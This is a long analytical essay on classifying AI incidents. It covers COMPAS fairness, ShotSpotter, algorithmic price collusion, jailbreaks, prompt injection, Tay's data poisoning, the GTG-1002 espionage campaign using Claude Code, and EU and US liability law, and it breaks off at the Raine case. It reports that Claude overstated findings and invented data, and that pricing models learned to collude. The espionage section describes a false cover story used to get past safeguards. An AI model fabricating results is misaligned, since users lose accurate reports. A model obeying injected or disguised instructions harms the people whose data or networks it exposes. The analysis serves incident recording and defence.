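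ProPublica examined how COMPAS, a tool Northpointe developed to predict reoffending, had labelled 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending for 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants.

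Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how, using four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk.

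In any group, they must satisfy this identity:

*FPR* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

The identity comes from counting people. The share of the group that reoffends and gets a high-risk label is *p* × (1 − *FNR*). For each of those people, there are (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* people with the same label who don't reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly labelled high-risk, and dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk.

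Suppose two towns use the same score and differ only in their base rates of reoffending. In both, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend, and 60% of reoffenders had been labelled high-risk.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 200 | 80 |
| Reliability of the label (*PPV*) | 300 of 500, or 60% | 120 of 200, or 60% |
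| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

Someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in Town A as in Town B. Raising Town B's false positive rate to 40% would make it equal to Town A's, but 320 people in Town B would then be wrongly labelled. Even if all 200 reoffenders there were also labelled high-risk, only 38% of the people with that label would reoffend, so the label would be much less reliable than in Town A.

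In the Florida data, Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these and the reliability and false negative rates above, the identity gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported. Once the label was equally reliable for both groups, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable, although the choice of cutoff affects how much of it falls on false positives and how much on false negatives.

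ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction changes the base rates and the reliability of the label, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the disagreement remains.

Researchers still disagree about whether unequal error rates show bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who wrote that most other researchers don't use false positive rates to measure racial bias. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical matter that depends on how a court uses the score. If a high-risk label added six months to a sentence, ProPublica's rates would mean that Black defendants who never reoffended served an average of 1.3 months more than white defendants who never reoffended.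 If the label brought help finding a job, the same difference in rates would favour Black defendants.

The conflict may be avoidable in principle. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal reliability and equal error rates can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. The proof establishes that such a rule can exist, but it doesn't show that a court could have found one for Broward County. Adding requirements won't settle the matter either, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair.

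Hoffmann files COMPAS under AI failures, which makes sense if the specification requires equal error rates. If it requires equal reliability, COMPAS met it, and the extra false alarms for Black defendants were a side effect. Like the health software, COMPAS also relies on an imperfect measure, since courts only know about offences that the police detect. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that measured crime partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. If police watched Black residents more closely, some of the difference in base rates would come from the policing, and the label's reliability would be less equal than it appears.

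### When the setting changes around the system

A system with a sensible target can still harm people through its effects on their time and habits. Hoffmann attributes the harm from Starbucks's forecast-based scheduling software to its one-sided design, which put the company's savings ahead of workers' need for predictable hours and incomes. A slightly better forecast of Tuesday's customers might change the shift of a barista who had already arranged childcare. Improving the forecasts wouldn't solve this, and could make it worse if managers changed shifts more often.

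Joh (2022) notes in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* that critics of police technology mostly discuss its flaws, although automation also changes the environment of policing. One well-measured example is Chicago's use of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and alerts the police.

*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) examines the introduction of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, in 12 of Chicago's 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Its alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day. Each took around 20 minutes to investigate and usually involved several officers, so together they took roughly 75 officer-hours a day. Chicago gave the alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls, so both drew on the same officers.

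Districts received the sensors at different times, and some never did, so the study could compare changes in response times between them. After the sensors arrived, dispatchers took about a minute longer (23%) to send an officer to an urgent 911 call, and officers reached the scene about two minutes later (13%). The chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty and when there were more alerts, which supports the explanation that officers were busy elsewhere. The arrival figure is less reliable than the dispatch figure because about 45% of arrival times were missing. The study found no significant change in gun arrests or in the number of victims of gun violence.

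People disagree about whether ShotSpotter works as specified. Its vendor has claimed 97% accuracy, but Topper and Ferrazares say nobody has independently tested that figure. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) cites research that found an extremely high false positive rate. False alarms would mean that some of the wasted time is due to malfunction. But an officer who spends 20 minutes looking for evidence of a real gunshot is as unavailable as one who spends that long on a firework, so perfect accuracy wouldn't remove the delay unless it also reduced the number of alerts.

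In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts, to encourage interaction between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported on internal documents about the results. A like earned a post one point and a substantial comment earned 30, so a post that started an argument could rank highly. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had become more negative in response, and one Polish party's staff had raised the negative share of their posts from about half to 80%. This evidence is imperfect, because parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own tone. If the parties were right, the ranking changed what people wrote as well as what they saw, and a test on old posts would have missed the change in what they wrote.

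### When several systems interact

Sometimes the harm appears only when another company uses similar software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market where competing firms let learning programs set their prices. Each program saw the recent prices, estimated how profitable each possible price would be, and occasionally tried a different price. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate.

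They nevertheless learned to keep prices high. Profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. If two shops would each make $100 a day in full competition and $200 by acting as a monopoly, each would make $170 to $190. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, which made the original cut unprofitable, and both prices then gradually recovered. This is much like how cartels punish members who undercut them. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market far simpler than a real one, so the result alone didn't show that this was happening in real shops.

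Later work weakened that objection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices. These also reached prices above the competitive level, and needed only a few hundred rounds. The models' instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes to their wording affected how high the prices went. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations had adopted it from how prices moved, but the pattern fits the simulations.

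Unlike the landlords in the RealPage case, these shops don't need to share data or agree on anything. Each owner's software finds profitable prices, as it should, and customers pay more. The German result is also a difficult case for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, which is to look for structural causes when changing one person's behaviour would make little difference. If either of two stations had gone back to setting prices by hand, margins would probably have fallen, yet it's hard to say what either owner did wrong.

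### When a side effect stops being unintended

All of these harms may be unexpected at first. Once someone in charge learns about them, keeping the system unchanged is a choice, and "unintended" becomes a less accurate description. That point could come with the first complaint, internal study or contract renewal.

A single complaint is usually too little for a company to conclude that its software is causing harm. It shows that one person is unhappy, but the company may not be able to tell whether the software is responsible. Hoffmann reports that people in Arkansas complained repeatedly about software that had cut their hours of home care, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. That was a malfunction, but a side effect can be just as hard to trace. Complaints still give a company a reason to check, and ignoring many similar ones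 could be reckless.

Public complaints can show that a company knew about a side effect. In August 2014, The New York Times described how Starbucks's scheduling affected one barista's family, and the company promised improvements almost immediately. In 2015 the newspaper reported that many stores were falling short of those promises. By then, Starbucks could hardly call erratic schedules unforeseen, even if it still didn't want them.

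An internal study is a better dividing line because it can show a pattern and its cause. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the health software, the company repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. From then on, the company knew the effect of its prediction target. It worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At Facebook, according to Hagey and Horwitz, staff studied the angry posts and proposed fixes, and the company adopted some of them for political and health content. But Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, resisted extending one fix if it would reduce interaction between users too much.

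If coders relied on internal studies to decide whether side effects were intended, a company could keep its side effects "unintended" by never looking for them. Coders would also need to treat a decision not to investigate repeated warnings as evidence, much as the Model Penal Code treats people who avoid finding out.

Contract renewals are easier for outsiders to see because they have a date and need someone's approval. In Chicago, the finding about slower 911 responses was public before the city decided ShotSpotter's future. Vogel (2024) publicised it that January in *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?*, though he mistakenly took the delay to affect responses to ShotSpotter alerts. Mukherjee and Chang report that in February the city announced it would end the contract and stop using the system by 22 September. Any delays in those last months were a foreseeable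 result of phasing the system out slowly, but the city wasn't necessarily reckless, because it may have had good reasons for a gradual exit.

Another side effect of ShotSpotter was that Chicago police used its alerts as grounds for stopping people nearby. A federal court questioned in 2020 whether a single alert could justify a stop, according to Mukherjee and Chang, but the city kept using the system for another four years. In August 2025 it settled a class action by agreeing, as a matter of policy, that an alert alone doesn't justify a stop or a pat-down. The city therefore can't plausibly call future stops based on an alert alone an unforeseen effect of the technology, although the settlement isn't a finding about what officials knew.

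Other cities now have to decide how far Chicago's experience applies to them. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that average response times fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that lost their sensors. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) describes how Chicago's mayor used the analysis to defend his decision to drop the system. SoundThinking, the vendor, objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a before-and-after comparison is "not a rigorous causal evaluation". The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, because the improvement is more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the sensors, so something else probably changed as well.

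The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* argues that the trade-offs depend on each police department's ability to respond to alerts. A city with plenty of spare officers could read the Chicago research, renew its contract and reasonably expect no delays. A city already short of officers has much less excuse for renewing without checking. If its 911 responses slow down, a coder could record delays before the renewal as unintended and delays after it as a risk the city had reason to expect.

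## Jailbreaks and third-party attacks

Sometimes an AI system does harm because someone manipulates it into doing what its developer tried to prevent. These cases are both misuse and malfunction, since a person intends harm and the system departs from its intended behaviour. By contrast, ShotSpotter slowed Chicago's emergency responses without anyone tampering with it.

When a fraudster jailbreaks a bank's AI assistant to get a scam letter, the jailbreak depends on both his request and the assistant's failure to refuse it. If the bank records only misuse, it may overlook a fault that the company supplying the assistant could reduce, and if it records only a malfunction, it overlooks a criminal who will probably try again elsewhere.

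When an attack succeeds, "malfunction" here means only that a safeguard didn't do its job. It doesn't mean that the developer was careless, because no safeguard on a chatbot resists every user, just as no lock resists every tool. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, report that leading language models remain vulnerable to many known attacks. Whether the developer was careless depends partly on whether it should have expected the attack.

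### Who the wrongdoer is

When someone jailbreaks an AI system to do harm, the wrongdoer is the user, and the victims are usually outside the conversation, like pensioners who receive a fraudster's letters. But a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the user meant harm, because some people are only testing safeguards. Hoffmann notes that most of the attacks on AI systems in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments and did no real-world harm.

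In prompt injection, the wrongdoer is a third party and the user is often a victim. A bank clerk who asks an AI assistant to summarise a complaint has done nothing wrong if text hidden in the complaint makes the assistant leak a customer's statements. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which lets an outsider hide instructions in the data. They compare it to a flaw that attackers have exploited in database software for decades.

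The term "prompt injection" can refer to attacks by users or by third parties. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "direct" if the user types the instructions and "indirect" if a third party plants them. Hoffmann describes jailbreaking as relying on prompt injection. Searching incident records for the term could therefore return cases where the user was the attacker along with cases where the user was the victim.

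The attacker can also be a crowd of users, as with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within about a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) classifies this as data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the data a system learns from. Tay learned from some of its past conversations, so what one group of users told it affected what it later told others. If Tay had only repeated users' words on request, the posts might have looked the same, but this would not have been data poisoning.

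Intent is harder to record for a crowd than for one person. Some of Tay's users may have wanted to spread hatred, and others to embarrass Microsoft or see what would happen. Labeling the incident "intentional" in a database attributes one aim to all of them. One person can also poison a system alone, as the contractor did by doctoring the bank's training data.

Hoffmann describes two other coordinated campaigns. In one, antisemitic groups got Google's image search to return offensive pictures for an innocent-sounding query. In the other, trolls filed so many reports against TikTok creators from minority groups that automatic moderation removed the creators' posts. It's less clear that these systems malfunctioned. Neither campaign had to get around a refusal, as a jailbreak does. The search engine matched words to pictures and the moderation system responded to the number of reports, as their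 developers intended.

Identifying the wrongdoer helps in choosing a remedy. A developer can suspend a jailbreaker's account, but suspending the clerk's account would punish a victim and leave the person who wrote the complaint free to send another. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions. The bank could have one model read complaints and give only a second model access to statements. Banning one member of a crowd achieves little, and filtering what the system learns from may be more effective.

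### What different schemes mean by "misuse"

Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted one list of machine-learning failures that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could all use. They listed 11 intentional and six unintentional kinds. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to subvert the system to get a wrong result, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe" outcome.

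"Intentional" here describes the attacker's aim, since the developer and deployer presumably want the system to work. The list covers only failures, so it leaves out a scam letter written by an assistant that nobody had told to refuse. The definition of unintentional failure requires a formally correct result, which fits a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. It doesn't fit another example under that heading, image-recognition systems that make more errors in fog, because a wrong answer isn't formally correct.

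Kumar and colleagues considered whether each attacker broke the traditional technical rules of access, and decided that in seven of the 11 attacks he didn't. Tay's attackers, for example, needed only to be Twitter users, and they sent messages as any authorised user could. Kumar and colleagues thought that they were not misusing the system in this technical sense, though most people would say that they misused it badly. The narrower meaning is still useful to lawyers, because laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access.

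Microsoft used the list to change how it develops software, and its engineers began checking machine-learning systems for these threats before deployment. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also discusses unintentional failures separately from attacks and refers readers to Microsoft's 11 categories.

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy in March 2025. It classifies attacks on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, partly by the attacker's goal:

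- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker stops other people from using the system properly.
- **Integrity violation:** the attacker makes the system produce what he wants instead of what it should.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker obtains restricted information.
- **Misuse enablement:** the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

The goal of a jailbreak is typically misuse enablement. Instructions hidden in a complaint could serve any of the other goals, by tying up the bank's assistant or by making it recommend a fraudulent investment or leak statements. Because one kind of attack can serve several goals, Vassilev and colleagues list some kinds more than once, so adding up the entries under each goal would overstate the number of kinds.

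In this taxonomy, "misuse enablement" covers getting past a restriction, whatever the attacker does next. A fraudster seeking money and a bored teenager might therefore be classified as having the same goal. The taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. It can help classify attacks, but it doesn't measure how common they are compared with ordinary malfunctions.

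Hoffmann discusses jailbreaks under "attacks on AI systems", even though the wrongdoer is a user, as in misuse. Her scheme allows a scam letter written by a jailbroken model to be labeled as both an attack and misuse. The campaigns against Google and TikTok count as misuse because the groups exploited the systems' normal functions.

| Case | Kumar and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Hoffmann |
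|---|---|---|---|
| Scam letter from an assistant with no relevant safeguard | No category | Not covered, since nobody gets around a restriction | AI misuse |
| Jailbroken scam letter | No category of its own; the closest is "reprogramming" a system for another task | Misuse enablement | Attack and AI misuse |
| Hidden instructions that leak statements | No category of its own | Privacy compromise | Attack |
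| Tay | Intentional failure, by data poisoning | Integrity violation, by data poisoning | Attack or AI misuse, depending on whether poisoning counts as a cyberattack |
| Misquoted overdraft fee | Unintentional failure, if poor testing was to blame | Not covered | AI failure |

Only some of these classifications come from the schemes' own examples, and the rest are based on the schemes' definitions. The 2019 list does not cover jailbreaks or hidden instructions, mostly because it appeared before chatbots built on large language models were in wide use.

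### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack in which the attackers' aim was fairly clear but the AI system's part was harder to classify. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The operators wanted intelligence from roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

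The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the operation as defensive testing. Organisations pay for such tests, and each task looked legitimate without the wider context, which Claude did not have.

The operators therefore misused Claude, and its safeguards failed. We need not suppose that Claude aimed to spy. Much of the same work could have been acceptable if the cover story had been true. In Shah and colleagues' scheme, Claude's part looks more like a mistake than misalignment, because the decisive fact was who was really asking, and that lay outside the model.

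Claude also malfunctioned in ways that hindered the attackers. According to Anthropic, it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A database that records only that a malfunction occurred would group the failed safeguard, which helped the attackers, with the invented results, which slowed them down.

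Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what to take. In one illustrative sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. If a database allows only one responsible entity, "Human" seems a better choice than "AI", even though Claude did most of the work, because people set the purpose and approved the important steps.

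heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several independent security specialists doubted Anthropic's account of how autonomous the attack was. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, critics suggested that Anthropic played down the human role. One of them, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get more cooperation from AI models than other people can.

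Anthropic's own evidence gives some support to these doubts. The company could see only what the operators did with Claude, so its estimate might leave out work they did without it, and the true human share could be larger than 10% to 20%.

Other critics objected to how Anthropic presented the case. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any particular finding is false. A consultant makes a more useful complaint in the same article, that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have been in their networks. Without them, outsiders could do little to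 check Anthropic's account.

These objections affect how much of the work a coder should attribute to Claude, but they don't change what the operators intended.

Anthropic treated the case as both misuse and malfunction. Over ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It also improved its software for detecting harmful cyber activity.

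### Three ways to code the same incidents

Reports of this kind now cover many more groups. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, has an entry titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The entry also lists a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 and tags it with 37 other groups. With that many cases, the rule for coding mixed ones can noticeably change the totals.

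Suppose the hypothetical bank records ten incidents in a year.

| Incident | Number | Who meant harm | Did the assistant fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam letter that no safeguard covered | 3 | User | No |
| Jailbroken scam letter | 2 | User | Yes |
| Hidden instructions that leak statements | 2 | Third party | Yes |
| Users teach the assistant to insult other customers | 1 | Crowd | Yes |
| Misquoted overdraft fee | 2 | Nobody | Yes |

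Someone intended harm in eight incidents, and the assistant failed in seven. Five incidents involved both, and the coding rule determines how those are classified.

| Coding rule | Totals | Remedy the totals suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One primary label, with intent taking priority | 8 misuse, 2 malfunction | Find and exclude wrongdoers |
| One primary label, with failure taking priority | 3 misuse, 7 malfunction | Repair the assistant |
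| Several labels | 8 misuse, 7 malfunction | Do both, without showing whom to exclude |
| A separate label for each actor | Users meant harm in 5, third parties in 2 and a crowd in 1; the assistant failed in 7 | Suspend abusive users, restrict what the assistant can do with outside material, filter what it learns from and correct its errors |

#### One primary label

If coders give each incident one label, the totals add up to ten and are easy to chart. But the bank could report either that 80% of its incidents were misuse or that 70% were malfunctions, depending on an instruction to coders that few readers will see.

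The automated MIT coding of 988 cases in the AI Incident Database gives each incident one domain of risk. It puts 283 under malicious actors and misuse, 261 under system failures and limitations, and 76 under privacy and security, which includes attacks on AI systems. A jailbreak that leads to fraud could reasonably go in any of these three. Moving 12 mixed incidents from misuse to system failures would make system failures the larger category.

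The same coding also gives each incident one entity and one intent. It marks 416 incidents as intentional but attributes only 281 in total to humans and eight to "other", so at least 127 must be both intentional and attributed to AI. In some of these, a person probably meant the harm and the coding named the AI system as the main cause, but the totals don't show how many.

#### Several labels

If coders can choose several labels, they can record both parts of a mixed case. Hoffmann used this rule for her random sample of 200 incidents, so her totals add up to more than 200. She linked 89 incidents to AI failures, so a failure contributed to about 45% of the sample. The other 55% were not necessarily misuse, and someone may have meant harm in some of the 89.

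*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) makes a related point about an older list of computer risks: if one case can involve several classes, the list is a system of descriptors rather than a taxonomy. This isn't a serious problem for an incident database, as long as people choose the right denominator for percentages. The bank's seven malfunctions are 47% of its 15 labels but 70% of its ten incidents, and the 70% figure is the one that shows how often the assistant failed.

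A more practical weakness is that the labels don't show who misused the system. The jailbroken letters and the leaked statements would both be labelled "misuse, malfunction". A manager who saw five such entries might check customers more strictly, which could deter the jailbreakers but wouldn't stop outsiders from sending in complaints with hidden text.

#### A label for each actor

Coding each actor separately avoids this. For GTG-1002, a coder could record that the operators meant harm, that Claude's safeguards failed, that Claude made up results, and that Anthropic didn't intend the attack. If later evidence showed that people had done half the work, the coder would change the entry for Claude's role but not the one for the operators' intent. With a single label, the same evidence might change the classification of the entire incident from "AI" to "human". Separate coding also works when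 an AI agent breaks its instructions without an attacker, because the coder can record that no person sought the harm.

Classifying each actor's intent separately takes more time and evidence. Coders may be unable to tell from news reports whether a harmful output came from a jailbreak or from a system with no safeguard, so they need an "unknown" option for each actor. They also need to treat a crowd as one actor. Otherwise, an incident like Tay could add thousands of wrongdoers to the totals and outweigh every other case in the database.

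I would still choose this rule for any database with the staff to apply it. Anyone who wants a simple total can calculate it from the separate entries, for example by counting the incidents in which at least one person meant harm, but they couldn't tell from the single label "misuse" whether the user was the attacker or the victim.

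## Foreseeable misuse and the responsibility of developers and users

Recording each actor separately shows who meant harm and whose system failed, but not who should have prevented the harm. Under both European and American law, that depends largely on how the developer should have expected people to use its product.

### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider of the hypothetical bank's assistant is the software company. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. If the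 manual limits the assistant to questions about accounts but the brochure offers it for deciding who gets a loan, lending decisions are arguably part of its purpose.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition mentions neither harm nor malice. A loan officer who pastes applicants' details into an AI assistant meant for customers and asks whom to accept is misusing it in this sense, even if she is only trying to save time. Someone coding incidents from European legal documents could therefore easily mistake "misuse" for evidence that the user meant harm.

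Article 9 sets out what a provider must do about foreseeable misuse. It applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for judging creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must keep repeating four steps throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended.
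2. Evaluate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that emerge from data on the system's use after its release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

Providers probably have to act against misuse as well as study it, although the fourth step refers only to the first and, read literally, could require them only to study it. A later paragraph of the same article requires providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps, and *Recital 65*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also calls for measures against misuse.

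The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and acceptable risk may remain. Recital 65 limits foreseeable misuse to what would result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and doesn't require providers to give a system extra training to resist it. In *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann describes the Act as combining precaution with proportionality, with providers applying measures that reflect the state of the art.

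If the assistant were a high-risk system, its maker would probably have to consider the loan officer's shortcut. The maker could block requests to rank applicants, or at least warn the bank about them. It couldn't do much about an officer who copied the applicants' details into another company's chatbot.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, under amendments published on EUR-Lex.

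### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The bank would change the customer assistant's purpose in this way if it officially adopted it for lending decisions. It would then have to meet the Article 9 duties even though it didn't build the software.

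The software company would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would normally have to help the bank. The July 2026 amendments require it to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. Authorities can fine companies that don't comply. But a company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms could be enough, and a bank that ignored it would have all the duties but could have little of the information needed to meet them.

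CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives an example. Suppose Microsoft's usage policy forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company may have changed Copilot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. A lawyer quoted in the article says the provisions could be a "massive time bomb". An employer could argue that one person's unauthorised use isn't the company's decision, but that argument is harder to maintain once managers know about the use.

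### Why general-purpose models strain these rules

All three articles are easiest to apply to a product with a specific purpose. A system built to read chest X-rays has an obvious purpose, so a hospital that used it on knee X-rays would be misusing it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that intended purpose and risk class can be harder to identify for general-purpose systems and AI agents.

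If misuse means use outside a system's intended purpose, what counts as misuse depends heavily on how the provider words that purpose. When a company advertises a chatbot for almost any task, hardly any use is misuse. If it listed only a few modest purposes instead, much of what the same people do with the same model would become misuse.

Article 9 has a related gap. If a provider excludes hiring from its chatbot's purposes, the chatbot may not count as high-risk. The provider then has no duty under Article 9 to study how recruiters misuse it, even if many do. Article 25 shifts the duty to the recruiters' employers, who usually know much less about the model. The Act's separate rules for providers of general-purpose models don't give the chatbot an intended purpose.

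Responsibility is also unclear after someone alters the model itself. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) examines whether the original provider, the modifier or both must then comply. In one of its scenarios, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the change takes about a third of the computing power used to build the original. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to misuse, because someone can often remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that amount, while a much larger modification might only add another language.

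### Product liability and divided fault

The AI Act regulates companies in advance, while product liability law decides who pays after someone gets hurt. Misuse can lead a court to find that the product wasn't defective, or to reduce what the maker owes.

In the United States, product liability rules vary by state. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. Those risks include the risks from foreseeable misuse. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair-maker should expect this even if the label warns against it.

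If the product was defective and the injured person was also careless, most states apply comparative fault. A jury that sets damages at $1 million and finds the injured person 40% responsible would typically award $600,000. Many states award nothing to someone who bears more than about half the fault.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and doesn't require injured people to prove that the maker was negligent. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.

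The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the customer who relied on the wrong overdraft fee would need another legal basis for a claim.

It also treats an injured person's fault differently from a third party's. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was careless. If a third party contributed to the harm, the maker of the defective product still owes the injured person the full amount, but may be able to recover some of it from the third party. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much this difference can matter.

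In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

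In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal. If a court had found the same defect under the EU directive, McGee's fault wouldn't have reduced Tesla's liability for compensation, because the victims weren't driving.

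The jury's percentages divide fault between the parties and don't measure intent, since nobody claimed that either party wanted a crash. A database that named McGee as the sole cause because he bore most of the fault would omit the finding against Tesla. McGee's inattention is also the kind of misuse that a carmaker should expect, because drivers were dropping things and looking for them long before cars could steer themselves.

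### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the role of usage policies

The *Raine* case involves a more vulnerable user and a much less clearly defined product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

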